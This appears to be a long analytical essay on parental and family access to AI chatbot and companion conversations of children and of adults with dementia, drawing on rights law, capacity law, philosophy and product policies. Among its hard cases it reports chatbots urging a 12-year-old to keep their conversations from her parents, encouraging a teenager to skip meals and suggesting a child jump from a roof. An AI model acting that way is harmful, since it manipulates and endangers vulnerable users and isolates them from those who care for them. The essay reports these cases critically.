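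Haber and Harel Ben Shahar defend the protective part of this argument for online life in general. They think teaching children about risks is essential but not enough, because a child may not realise that she is in danger, for instance if an adult poses as another child. Some parents also lack the time or skill to discuss these risks with their children. They therefore endorse what they call algorithmic parenting, in which software monitors the child's activity and notifies a parent when it detects a risk.

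They reject full monitoring, partly because it deters children from exploring and produces more than a parent can read. They add that it can mislead the child, who may assume that anything her parents don't object to is safe. In their design, the parent would learn only which category of risk the software had detected, such as emotional distress, explicit sexual content or irregular hours, and the child would decide how much more to tell. They also want a high threshold for alerts, so that a quarrel with a friend doesn't trigger one.

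They raise a philosophical objection to their own proposal. Worrying about a child is part of being a parent, and parents grow close to their children partly by trying to work out how the children feel. A parent who leaves the worrying to a machine may lose some of that closeness. They answer that alerts should supplement conversation and may prompt talks that both sides would otherwise avoid. This answer is persuasive for a family that rarely talks about such things, but less so if the alerts give a parent a false sense of safety.

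Another objection is that parents can be answerable for a child without seeing everything she does. They are answerable for her at school without hearing what she says there, because they rely on teachers. Citron and Waldman would similarly make companies responsible for most of the protection, because parents can't control the product and caregivers, who are more often women, already carry too much of the burden. This would be better if companies did the job well, but the record of safety alerts suggests that parents can't yet rely on companies to do so. Parents therefore still have a strong reason to watch for dangers and for the chatbot's faults, but that doesn't give the 15-year-old's mother a reason to read about the boy.

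### Evolving capacities and the UN Convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, protects both parental guidance and children's privacy. Its obligations fall on states rather than directly on parents. According to UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* (2026), every UN member state except the United States has ratified it. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' responsibility to give a child "appropriate direction and guidance" in exercising her rights, in a way consistent with her evolving capacities. Article 16 protects her from "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with her privacy, family, home or correspondence, so it permits some interference if there is a good enough reason.

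Evolving capacities are the skills, understanding and judgement that a child gradually acquires. They develop at different rates, so a 13-year-old may weigh evidence like an adult and still panic when a friend stops replying. UNICEF concludes that age alone is never an adequate measure of these capacities, although the law sometimes needs fixed age limits. The UN's *Statement of the Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2023) says that parents should move from directing a child to reminding and advising, and later to an exchange on an equal footing, with no fixed age for any of these steps.

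This goes further than the wording of Article 5. *The Principle of Evolving Capacities under the UN Convention* points out that the article recognises a child's right to suitable guidance more than a right to act independently, and that the term "evolving capacities" has taken on a broader role since 1989. A text published by the Council of Europe acknowledges that a few states fear that treating children as independent holders of rights undermines parents, and attributes this fear largely to a misreading of Article 5. The Committee holds that parents keep their responsibilities but must exercise them in ways that respect the child's rights.

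*General comment No. 25* (2021), by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, applies children's rights to digital life. The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries before writing it. The comment guides states but, unlike the Convention on the Rights of the Child, does not bind them. The Committee says that any interference with a child's privacy must have a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, be proportionate, use as little data as possible and serve the child's best interests. Digital surveillance should not be routine or indiscriminate, and the child, or the parent of a very young child, should know about it. Parents' own monitoring should be proportionate and suit the child's evolving capacities. The Committee also warns that careless monitoring may prevent a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive.

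Sending a parent every transcript of a 15-year-old's chats when there is no sign of danger is hard to reconcile with these conditions. Alerts fit them better because the parent sees much less. But the conditions on surveillance also cover the automated processing it involves, so a company that scans every message has to justify the scanning as well as the alert.

### Four hard cases

A 7-year-old with a talking toy has the weakest claim to privacy from her parents. She can't judge the toy's answers, and she has plenty of other chances to practise making decisions. Her parents need to know if it gives dangerous advice, as the Miko 3 robot did when it suggested jumping from the roof. They can reasonably read the transcript, but they should tell her that they do, because she may think that what she whispers to the toy stays secret. They shouldn't repeat it to visitors for a laugh, because that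 could humiliate her.

A 13-year-old boy asks a chatbot how people know whether they are gay. The question is harmless, but telling his parents about it could put him in danger. Citron and Waldman note that adults have beaten children or thrown them out after discovering their sexuality or gender identity from their private activity online. Most parents would not do this, and some would be sad to learn later that he had wondered about it alone. Others have religious beliefs they want to pass on. But parents can tell him that they will love him either way, or teach him what they believe, without knowing that he asked.

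A child's questions about sexuality should be private, so the subject should not appear even in a list of topics shown to his parents. Haber and Harel Ben Shahar suggest a list of good websites about sexuality that a child could visit without triggering an alert. A chatbot would need to exempt the whole subject from alerts, and alert his parents only to a separate sign of danger, such as an adult asking him for photographs.

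Suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot about contraception. The Committee calls for confidential access to trustworthy health information, but a chatbot isn't always trustworthy. If it wrongly tells her that a missed pill doesn't matter, she could become pregnant. Her mother might catch the mistake by reading the conversation, but a pharmacist could catch it too, and the chatbot should encourage the girl to ask one. If she expected her mother to read the question, she might not ask anyone. But if she adds that her boyfriend threatens her when she refuses sex, her mother should learn that someone may be coercing her, though the alert can leave out the contraception.

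In the last case, a chatbot tells a 12-year-old that her parents wouldn't understand her and that their talks should stay between the two of them. Privacy is supposed to let the child decide whom to tell, but this chatbot is pushing her towards telling nobody. The complaint over Adam Raine's death alleges something similar. The girl's parents should hear about what the chatbot said even if she has said nothing alarming and wants to keep the conversations private. But a chatbot can mention privacy innocently. Telling the 13-year-old that he needn't discuss his sexuality with anyone until he is ready leaves the choice to him, whereas telling him never to discuss it with his parents does not.

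### Showing the AI's words without the child's

The 12-year-old's parents need to know what the chatbot said to her, but not necessarily what she said to it. The arguments for privacy apply only to her words, so they give the company no reason to hide the chatbot's replies from her parents. A friend's letters to her would be private too, but in this case no second person's confidences need protecting. In principle, then, a company may show parents the AI's side of a conversation while withholding the child's.

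The AI's replies often reveal what the child asked. If the AI wrote "Lots of boys your age wonder whether they're gay", a 13-year-old's parents could work out almost everything he had asked. Other replies are unclear without the question. "Yes, that should be fine" could be about a second biscuit or a second dose of painkillers. A transcript with the child's messages removed would therefore often expose the child and still leave the parents unable to judge the AI.

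Describing the AI's fault would be better than quoting its replies. The company could notify the 12-year-old's parents that the chatbot had encouraged her to hide their conversations from her family. Her parents would then learn what the product had done without seeing what she had confided to it. She should receive the same notice, because she may have believed the chatbot. Parents can also test a chatbot with invented questions on their own account, which exposes nothing about the child. But the chatbot may behave differently with a child who has talked to it for months and whose details it has stored.

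A company cannot describe some of its chatbot's faults without exposing the child. In the conversation about Maya, the chatbot encouraged the 15-year-old to skip lunch. Any useful notice about that would reveal that she had discussed skipping meals. The company should treat such a notice as a safety alert and send it only if the danger is serious enough to justify disclosing what she said.

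## Consent, capacity and earlier wishes in adults with dementia

Much of the case for a child's privacy depends on the adult she will become. The 78-year-old has been an adult for decades, and his family knows his settled habits about what he tells people. He may, for example, have told his wife everything and his children very little. His daughter can remember what he minded at 60, while the 15-year-old's mother can only guess whether her daughter will one day mind that her conversations were read.

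He also has an adult's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, but presumes this of only some children. Nobody has to prove that a 7-year-old can't manage her own privacy, but anyone who wants to overrule the man should first have to show that he can't make the decision himself.

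Parents can plan to look at less each year as their child's abilities grow, but the man's abilities are declining, and unevenly. He may be clear-headed in the morning and confused by evening, and an infection can make him much worse for a fortnight. If his daughter sets her access to suit his worst week, she will see more than she needs to in all the others.

### Capacity, one decision at a time

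Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be able to choose his lunch but not to sell his flat, so the diagnosis doesn't settle what he can decide. Assessors usually look for four abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice. The same four apply to the question "May your daughter read what you tell the companion?"

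| Ability | What he needs to do | A sign that he can't |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp that the speaker keeps his words and that she can read them on her phone | He thinks the voice is a woman in the next room |
| Appreciation | See that this applies to him and to what he said last night | He agrees that such machines keep records, but is sure that his doesn't |
| Reasoning | Weigh her worry about him against things he would rather she didn't know | He says yes because "the captain ordered it" |
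| Expressing a choice | Give an answer that stays the same long enough to act on | He says yes and no by turns within a minute |

In *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) used a simple check of understanding that would work here. They described a monitoring device and asked people to explain it in their own words. An answer passed if it covered what information the device collected, who received it and how that person would see it.

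The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, has a slightly different list of requirements. A person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. They meet the first requirement if they can understand an explanation suited to them, such as one in simple language. Mental Health Law Online's *MCA s3 text* reproduces a further subsection, under which remembering the information for only a short time does not by itself mean that a person lacks capacity.

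The man could therefore give valid consent at ten in the morning and forget it by noon. This would hardly matter for a flu jab, because the nurse would have given it by then. But permission to read his conversations continues from day to day. Days later, he may be confiding in the companion with no idea that anyone else will see what he says, so he can't choose his words accordingly. His daughter should therefore ask often, and for less each time. He may have the capacity to answer "May I look at what you told it last night?" but not to decide whether she may read everything from now on, which is much harder to weigh.

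*Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, explains that friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward everyday decisions, while harder ones may need a professional. If reading the companion's record counts as an everyday decision, the daughter will judge whether her father has the capacity to refuse her.

Families can be poor judges of whether a relative understands monitoring. Berridge and Wetle interviewed ten mothers who received meals at home and showed no sign of dementia, and separately interviewed an adult child of each. All ten mothers correctly explained location tracking, activity sensors and web cameras. All ten children had thought their mothers wouldn't understand these technologies, and seven felt that full understanding wasn't important. Doubts about a parent with dementia will more often be right, but children who underrate a mother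 without dementia this badly will probably underrate one who has it too. If a family wants full transcripts, a nurse or doctor with no stake in the answer should ask the person whether they agree.

### Whether earlier wishes still count

If the man can't decide, someone else has to decide for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal order. The decision-maker first follows any instructions he left, known as an advance directive. If there are none, she works out what he would have chosen. If she knows too little about him to do that, she chooses what would be good for him in general. This order favours his earlier wishes, which is a problem if he now wants something else.

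The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defends it. Dworkin (1986) observes that we can consider a person with dementia as he is at present, or in the light of a whole life of which dementia is the last stage, and that the two views can conflict. His argument for the second has four steps:

1. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying music, and critical interests in seeing what they value come about.
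2. Others can serve a critical interest without the person knowing. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death.
3. A person's most important interests are those he formed while he could run his life by his own convictions.
4. If he loses that ability altogether, those interests are still his, and they outweigh what he now seems to want.

The fourth step applies to fewer people than it might seem to. Dworkin doesn't think losing the ability to make one complicated decision is enough for it to apply, and many people with moderate dementia may not have lost as much capacity as he requires.

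His argument works unusually well for privacy, because secretly reading the man's conversations can wrong him even if he never finds out, and the same is true for the 15-year-old.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1986 that a decision can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the person who has to live with it. She thought it sad if someone's past interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can now put that right. She also argued that dementia may change someone so much that the earlier wishes belong to a different person. Her first argument is more convincing for surgery than for transcripts. An operation affects the body the man has now, but much of what he tells the companion is about his past. If he kept quiet for 40 years about a love affair in Valparaíso, anyone who reads about it today uncovers a secret that belongs to his younger self and to the woman.

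Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of Dworkin's reasoning but denies that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on it. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may care deeply about her family or about helping others, but be too confused to do much about either. Jaworska argues that the woman's present values should govern as long as she has them, and that the decision-maker should help her live by them.

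Others ask for even less. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks that people's present choices deserve protection as long as they can exercise their will at all, and *Advance decisions in dementia* defends a right to make choices in the present because doing so gives people a sense of liberty. Walsh writes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that most philosophers have sided with the earlier wishes, while clinicians tend to follow the present ones. Jaworska's position is probably the most useful to families because they can look for signs that the person still values things, though they may find it hard to tell a value from a passing impulse.

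### Two people whose wishes changed

Imagine a retired accountant who was always private. He never let his family open his post, and he left the room to take phone calls. Now he has moderate dementia and cheerfully tells his AI companion about his debts, his bowels and his first love. When his son asks whether he may read the conversations, the father says he can read any of them.

Dworkin's argument suggests that the son should not read his father's conversations with the AI, and Dresser's suggests that he may. For Jaworska, it would depend on whether the father now values being known by his son or has merely lost his inhibitions, as people with dementia sometimes do. If he saves his best stories for his son, the closeness probably matters to him, but his permission means much less if he tells the same stories to strangers.

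The son could sensibly listen to anything his father wants to tell him without treating one cheerful remark as permission to read every transcript. The father loses little, since he can still say whatever he likes. The son could also reasonably conclude that his father would accept safety alerts. Even if his father once wrote "I don't want people knowing my business", he was hardly thinking of a machine that might give him the wrong dose of his tablets. Barzun (2023) argues in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority* that if a directive is vague, the person deciding may take a fresh look at the patient's whole life, including his character since the dementia began.

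A retired teacher might agree in writing, soon after her dementia diagnosis, that her husband could read all her conversations with an AI. Two years later, she might snatch his tablet from him and say, "Those are mine," whenever she sees her words on it.

Dworkin's argument seems to favour the husband, but his wife allowed him to read her conversations and didn't instruct him to. Stopping would break no promise to her earlier self, and continuing upsets her. He should stop routinely reading them and try to find out what she minds. She may not object to her sister reading the same conversations, or she may have a good reason to distrust him. The decision would be harder if she had written, "Keep reading even if I object, because I'll get suspicious like my mother did." She would then have foreseen this objection, and her earlier wish would deserve more weight.

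In both cases, one wish permits reading and the other forbids it. For routine reading, the refusal should usually take priority, because a relative can start reading later but can't undo having read a transcript. However, the man who asks his companion where his dead wife is can't report what it tells him, so a cruel answer may go unnoticed if nobody reads the conversation. His daughter can reduce that risk by asking the companion the same question herself.

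### Agreement and refusal without capacity

A person who can't give valid consent may still assent (agree willingly) or dissent (refuse). They can dissent without words, for instance by putting a cushion over the AI's speaker.

For *The experiences of people with dementia and intellectual disabilities with surveillance technologies*, Niemeijer, Depla and colleagues (2015) observed residents of a nursing home for people with dementia and of a care facility for people with intellectual disabilities. Boards representing the residents and their relatives gave written consent, and the researchers sought the residents' own assent with a specially written leaflet. Residents or their representatives could withdraw at any time.

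Assent is easy to overestimate. People who depend on others often agree to please them, and no one can object to something they don't know about. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) points out that a patient can choose not to wear a device, but can avoid a sensor in the room only by refusing consent or staying out of its range. An app on the daughter's phone is even easier to miss, so if her father never mentions it, she can't conclude that he agrees. She could ask him, "I read what you told it about Mum. Was that all right?" The companion could also have a spoken command that keeps a conversation out of her view.

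A carer who gave way to every refusal could never wash or dress some people with dementia. How much a refusal counts should depend on how often the person repeats it and what would happen if the carer accepted it. A daughter who merely wants to read ordinary conversations can nearly always accept a refusal.

### Deciding for someone or helping them decide

Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker tries to reach the decision the person would have made with capacity. This respects the person's individuality, but it requires the decision-maker to know the person's values. Berridge and Wetle cite a 2011 study by Reamy and colleagues of 266 pairs, each a person with mild to moderate dementia and a carer. The carers consistently underestimated how much the person with dementia cared about autonomy, control, family, safety and not being a burden. A daughter who wants to read her father's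 conversations with an AI also has a motive to believe that he would have let her.

A best-interests judgement is a decision about what would be good for the person with dementia. Decision-makers have often made it generically, by considering what a reasonable person would want and concentrating on comfort and safety. On that approach, a worried relative could justify reading almost anything. But the standard can be applied less crudely, because getting what you care about is a large part of what is good for you. If a man has always hated being fussed over, being left alone is in his interests too.

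Some adults with intellectual disabilities have never been able to make certain complex decisions, so they have no earlier choice to reconstruct, and the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser doesn't arise. They may still have strong and very personal attachments, for example to a friend or to dancing, and the person deciding for them should start from those.

Many adults with an intellectual disability can decide for themselves. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* stresses that nobody is incapable just because they have a learning disability, the usual British term for intellectual disability. For example, a 30-year-old woman with a mild intellectual disability might talk to a chatbot about her boyfriend. Her mother has read her messages since she was at school and sees no reason to stop. With a few pictures showing who can see what, the daughter may be able to say that she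 wants her mother to stop. Unlike the 78-year-old, she may also get better at deciding whom to trust if she has the chance to practise, so the argument from development applies to her as well as to a teenager.

The pictures are a simple form of supported decision-making, which means helping a person to decide instead of deciding for them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires states to give them access to the support they need to use it, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further and called on states to replace systems in which one person decides for another. It said that if nobody can establish what someone wants, others should follow the best interpretation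 of that person's will and preferences rather than their own idea of the person's best interests.

Critics doubt that relying on a person's will and preferences can work for everyone. In late dementia, a person may express no preference about who reads a transcript, and the best interpretation of their will then differs little from substituted judgement. Following a person's present preference can also lead to serious harm to them.

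Support can also turn into pressure. Nine of the ten adult children in Berridge and Wetle's study were confident that they could talk their mothers into accepting monitoring, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." A daughter who explains the guardian view to her father while hoping he will agree to it has a conflict of interest. But leaving people out altogether is worse, and it is common. *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age* (Berridge and Turner, 2024) describes a widespread but mistaken belief that people with mild to moderate dementia can't or don't want to take part in decisions about their care.

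### Safety, relief and being watched

Most research on monitoring in dementia care concerns cameras, location trackers and movement sensors. These devices show where people are and what they do, while a transcript also shows what they think, so objections to the devices probably apply at least as strongly to transcripts.

Niemeijer and colleagues observed that the technology gave some residents new places to wander, although some got lost there. Others resisted it because they felt stigmatised, missed having company or disliked being "watched". The researchers thought the devices were designed for an ideal user quite unlike the vulnerable people who had them.

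Relatives tend to be keener. In Berridge and Wetle's ten families, these were the numbers willing to consider each technology, now or later:

| | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 | 7 |
| Activity sensors | 3 | 6 |
| Web cameras | 1 | 7 |

Three of the children were already thinking of installing a camera and said it wouldn't affect their mothers' privacy at all. Their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy. The sample is tiny, but whenever a mother and child disagreed, the child was the one in favour.

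The mothers wanted privacy partly so they could take forbidden food from the fridge without a telling-off, and most worried about keeping a romance private. One told the interviewer that she was in love and felt 35 again. Berridge and Wetle object to the common idea that older people trade privacy for independence, because someone whose children can see everything may not feel independent. If the 78-year-old has grown fond of a woman at his day centre, he might tell the companion long before he tells his daughter.

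Carers' relief is a real benefit. Lahr and colleagues describe the fear of accidents as a constant burden on carers, and note that patients are often willing to give up some privacy to lighten it. A daughter who sleeps better may go on caring for longer. But if relief is her reason for wanting an alert or a transcript, she should say so rather than claim it is for her father's safety. Relief can also lead to neglect. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge, Porwal and colleagues cite a study of families in which sensors led carers to visit less and to restrict the person's movements.

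It isn't clear when monitoring without consent is acceptable. As dementia gets worse, people need more monitoring and are less able to consent to it. Lahr and colleagues recommend an unobtrusive sensor for a patient with advanced dementia who can't consent and is likely to fall. The sensor alerts the nurses when he tries to get up. They assume this is in his interests. The sensor need not identify him, and it reveals almost nothing except that he is leaving his bed.

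This reasoning could justify a narrow safety alert from an AI companion, but hardly a transcript. Lahr and colleagues warn that relatives may be curious about things that should stay private. They also argue that monitoring does no harm in itself and that hospitals presumably won't misuse what they learn. That assumption is less safe in a family, because a son may not forget reading what his father really thinks of him.

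They also note that a hidden sensor spares the patient the stigma of a visible one, but he is more likely to forget that it is there. With an AI companion, forgetting is a greater danger than stigma, because he will speak as freely as if he were alone. It would be less elegant but more honest for the companion to remind him aloud, perhaps each morning, who can read the record.

Nursing homes, as well as families, can set the terms of monitoring. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* points out that some nursing homes monitor residents unless they opt out, and that a person who struggles to find a place anywhere may not have freely chosen a home with surveillance. Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2019) note in *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'* that the debate about safety and autonomy tends to overlook staff. An AI companion that records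 a resident may also record the care worker dressing him.

### Choosing an observer in advance

People in the early stages of dementia can record their wishes while they still have capacity. In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) tested a web tool for doing this, called Let's Talk Tech. A person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a carer go through the benefits and risks of location tracking, home sensors, web cameras and artificial companion robots. The person then records whether she would want each one, on what conditions, and what she would prefer instead. The pair can change the answers later.

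Twenty-nine pairs, nearly all married couples, completed the study. About half found parts of it uncomfortable, but they all thought it was worth it. The tool suited people with early dementia best. Some people were unsure what a companion robot could do, so their answers about robots may be the least reliable. The study didn't test whether carers later followed the recorded wishes, but doctors might help them do so. *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later survey in which 30 of 32 clinicians wanted to see their patients' reports.

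ChatGPT already lets adults name one other adult to be alerted if they may be at serious risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026). The contact must accept within a week. If software detects signs of such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send a short notice, as they do with the alerts for parents. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

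The current rules, in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, mention only suicide. The notice says the subject came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to get in touch, but includes none of the conversation. If the user hasn't received the warning, no reviewer reads the conversation for this purpose and the contact receives no notice. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

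This is a good model of consent for an adult who has capacity. She chooses who hears about her, knows what they will learn and can change her mind. It would need several changes to work for someone with early dementia.

She would need to choose what triggers a notice. Besides suicide risk, she might want her contact to know if she tells ChatGPT that she is lost, or asks three times in an hour whether she has taken her tablets. The notice would also need to contain more detail. OpenAI suggests that contacts begin with questions such as "How are you feeling?", but she may have forgotten the conversation by the time her brother calls, so he would need to know roughly when it took place and what had frightened her.

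One contact isn't enough for an illness that lasts years, because many people would name a husband or wife of the same age, who may die or fall ill first. People should therefore be able to name a successor, and they would also need reminders. In the survey by Berridge, Porwal and colleagues of 825 American adults, about a quarter of whom had memory problems or had seen a doctor about them, 76% thought it very or extremely important that a technology remind them now and then what it collects, 94% that they be able to pause it, and 67% that they be asked whether they had changed their minds. The respondents were volunteers and unusually well educated, but people with less experience of computers would probably need such reminders more.

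Ending the arrangement is the hardest part to design. She can currently remove her brother as her contact at any time, which is right while she has capacity. Later she might remove him by accident, or because the illness has made her suspicious of him. If the system ignored her, he would keep receiving notices she no longer wanted him to have. It could instead stop the notices at once, ask her again on another day, and tell a second person, whom she had chosen in advance, that she might need help with the decision.

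## What families see from AI used by adults with dementia or other cognitive impairment

Several companies sell AI companions that talk to an older person and send reports to the family. Relatives typically get health updates, mood scores or short summaries of conversations, but not transcripts. A user with dementia may not remember the conversations well enough to correct these reports.

### ElliQ and its family apps

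Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a talking robot that resembles a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. The company designed it for people aged 60 and over who spend most of the day alone, and it often starts conversations itself. The company did not design it for people with severe cognitive impairment, but the 78-year-old's dementia is moderate, so his family might reasonably buy him one.

Intuition Robotics launched an app for carers in January 2025. According to The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025), carers can use it to track the user's health and activity, set goals for ElliQ to promote, and receive alerts about significant changes in health or behaviour. Intuition Robotics' *The companion robot developed for aging loved ones* quotes an article in The Verge that mentions alerts about a parent who has slept badly or feels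 sick. The full app is for the user's primary contact, but other relatives can join to communicate with the user.

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Connect* is an app for people the user has saved as contacts. They can suggest reminders, which the user has to approve, and see whether the user is keeping up with medication. These descriptions of the app do not mention transcripts, so a daughter could learn that her father had missed a tablet without reading what he told ElliQ about his wife.

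Intuition Robotics promises on its page of common questions to share information with relatives or carers only if the user explicitly tells ElliQ to. With the user's consent, ElliQ updates the primary contact about changes such as pain or feeling unwell. But the company's *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) allows it to share personal information in an emergency without telling the user. The company collects the contents of conversations and keeps personal information for at least six years after someone stops using ElliQ, unless they withdraw consent.

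*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of ethics in which ElliQ's maker promises to make sure that the user "truly understands" any sharing they agree to. If a carer suggests a goal, such as a daily walk, ElliQ asks the user to agree before promoting it. Health professionals whom the user has connected can set some goals themselves. The paper's seven authors include ElliQ's chief executive and product lead, so the paper is a good guide to what the company intends but weak evidence that users understand what they agree to.

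Users differ in how freely they talk. One woman told Fortune (2023) that she shared nothing too personal with ElliQ because she did not quite trust a listening device. Another, quoted on the company's page for families, found herself telling ElliQ things she otherwise told only her closest friends. The second woman has much more to lose if the company's sharing rules fail. The man may be in her position without knowing it if he has forgotten giving ElliQ permission.

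### Phone calls with a summary afterwards

Other services ring the older person on an ordinary phone. Joy Calls sends family carers a short update after every call, according to GamesBeat's *Joy Calls launches nationwide as AI phone companion for seniors*. Relatives can give it personal details beforehand so that the AI has something to talk about. inTouch costs about $30 a month and sends the family a summary labelled with the person's mood, according to Latin Times. AloneAssist opened to American families in May 2026. It sends its daily summary to siblings, other relatives and neighbours at the same time, according to an announcement carried by Age in Place Tech.

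Some services let the person who takes the calls decide whether relatives see summaries. Stayin in Touch's *Keeping Connected* says that relatives see them only with that person's explicit consent. From Guilt to Good, a podcast about caring for ageing parents, similarly says that older adults who use a service called Donna should control whether anyone else gets the summaries.

Stayin in Touch also gives each person a mood score from 0 to 10, and labels an example score of 3.5 "Needs attention". Such a score is hard to interpret. If the 78-year-old asked about his wife during a call, his score might fall because he missed her, or because the AI had just told him that she was dead. His daughter would respond very differently in each case, but she couldn't check what was said because the service never stores full transcripts. This protects his privacy, but it also prevents anyone from checking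 a doubtful summary.

The summaries could also change how often relatives ring him. Calvo and Peters (2025) warn in *Convivial Conversational Agents* that AI in dementia care may displace conversations between people. A son who reads "good spirits" every evening may feel that he has done his duty, but "he talked about his old ship" could give a son who lives abroad something to ring about. The US National Council on Aging (NCOA) advises families to schedule regular talks with the older person about how they are using the AI. These talks don't reduce the person's privacy, though they work less well once the person can't remember the conversations with the AI.

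### What people with cognitive impairment say about oversight

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment. They interviewed 31 of them, 22 with mild impairment and nine with moderate. Carers, roughly half of them doctors and half relatives, spoke for the other 14, including all 11 people with severe impairment. The researchers asked about AI that people already used, rather than testing any products or features. People used it mostly for medical questions, managing their health or exercising their memory. Twelve of the 45 had used a conversational companion.

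Some of these systems gave relatives both information and power over decisions. One told a 70-year-old man to show its answer to his daughter and not to decide alone. Another required a second person to confirm by face recognition before a 60-year-old man could change the time of a reminder. Some health apps sent abnormal readings straight to carers.

People with mild impairment often resented this. A 67-year-old man who had to keep consulting his family said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Carers tended to like the same features because they reduced risk and made someone accountable. Berridge and Wetle found a similar split between mothers and their adult children over home monitoring. Both sides have a point. Relatives often have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, but a wrong reminder time is a small mistake, and a man who can no longer change his own reminder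 loses some independence.

These objections were almost absent from the accounts of people with severe impairment. One carer said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn against treating the lack of objections as contentment. People with severe impairment used AI less and expected less of it, and their carers often operated it for them. They may also have been less able to notice a restriction or complain about it.

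Another reason for caution is that carers spoke for everyone in the severe group, so the complaints may have disappeared partly because the researchers no longer heard from the people who would have made them. Still, some acceptance is probably genuine. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry about getting such limited information, but that it now suited him.

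Meng and colleagues suggest that a system should relax its oversight when someone repeatedly shows good judgement in small matters, and that users should be able to say which decisions they can handle alone. They also point out that carers' satisfaction can be a misleading way to judge a product, because the more a product discourages the person from taking part, the fewer objections a carer will see and the better the product may look.

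### What older adults would share

Viranda, Wang and colleagues asked more directly about sharing in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), but their participants mostly had good memory and thinking. They enrolled 98 older adults online and analysed data from the 80 who completed the study, who were aged 65 to 80. Over three days, each talked to a voice assistant called ARC on a tablet, in up to six sessions on subjects such as mood, memory, exercise and the past. The 473 analysed sessions averaged six minutes.

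Participants also rated imaginary uses of their information from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). The assistant might use it to personalise its help, or pass it to a clinician or a "care partner", such as a relative or home aide. These are some of the average ratings:

| Information | Used by the assistant | Shared with clinicians | Shared with care partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, steps and other data from a wearable device | 5.50 | 5.60 | 5.25 |
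| Summaries written by AI | 5.58 | 5.50 | 5.06 |
| Chat history | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.79 |
| Voice recordings | 5.21 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Life stories from sessions about the past | 5.04 | 4.14 | 4.59 |

The average ratings are all above the midpoint of 4, so these participants were fairly willing to share overall. But they disagreed widely about sharing with care partners, with a standard deviation (how far ratings typically fall from the average) of about two points for chat history and recordings. Many people must have been uncomfortable with a relative reading or listening to their conversations, and a company that switched sharing on for everyone would be ignoring them.

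Participants slightly preferred sharing summaries to sharing chat history, but the difference was not statistically significant when averaged over all three uses. They were clearly less comfortable with recordings. Since these older adults did not find summaries much more private than chat history, the best argument for giving families summaries may be that they save time.

The findings on life stories are the most relevant to the 78-year-old, who tells his companion about his years at sea. Participants were much less willing to share life stories than health data. They preferred to share the stories with a care partner rather than a clinician, but preferred the clinician for health data, summaries and recordings. A family app that hides his blood pressure but passes on his memories would go against what many of these people wanted.

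The ratings measure how comfortable people felt about an imagined flow of information, not what they expected a product to do or how they would feel after a daughter had quoted their words back to them. Participants were also used to technology (89% had used ChatGPT). Viranda and colleagues say the study cannot support conclusions about people with mild cognitive impairment, the group ARC is eventually meant for. They recommend separate permissions for the AI, clinicians and care partners, which the user can change later.

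### When ordinary talk reveals decline

Like a teenager's transcript, a transcript from a man with dementia shows what he is thinking about, but it also shows how well he can think. He can avoid mentioning a love affair, but he can't choose to stop repeating a question or forgetting the word for "kettle". Even a usage report may reveal a change, such as a rise from three to nine conversations before noon.

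Intuition Robotics presents ElliQ's monitoring of its users as a benefit. According to The Robot Report, ElliQ monitors shifts in sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert relatives and clinicians. It can also use ordinary conversation, such as a chat about a trip to the market, to score how independently someone manages everyday tasks. The company can share this score with long-term care providers. An Intuition Robotics brochure lists "communication cues" among the early signs of change, along with short screening tests for depression and anxiety.

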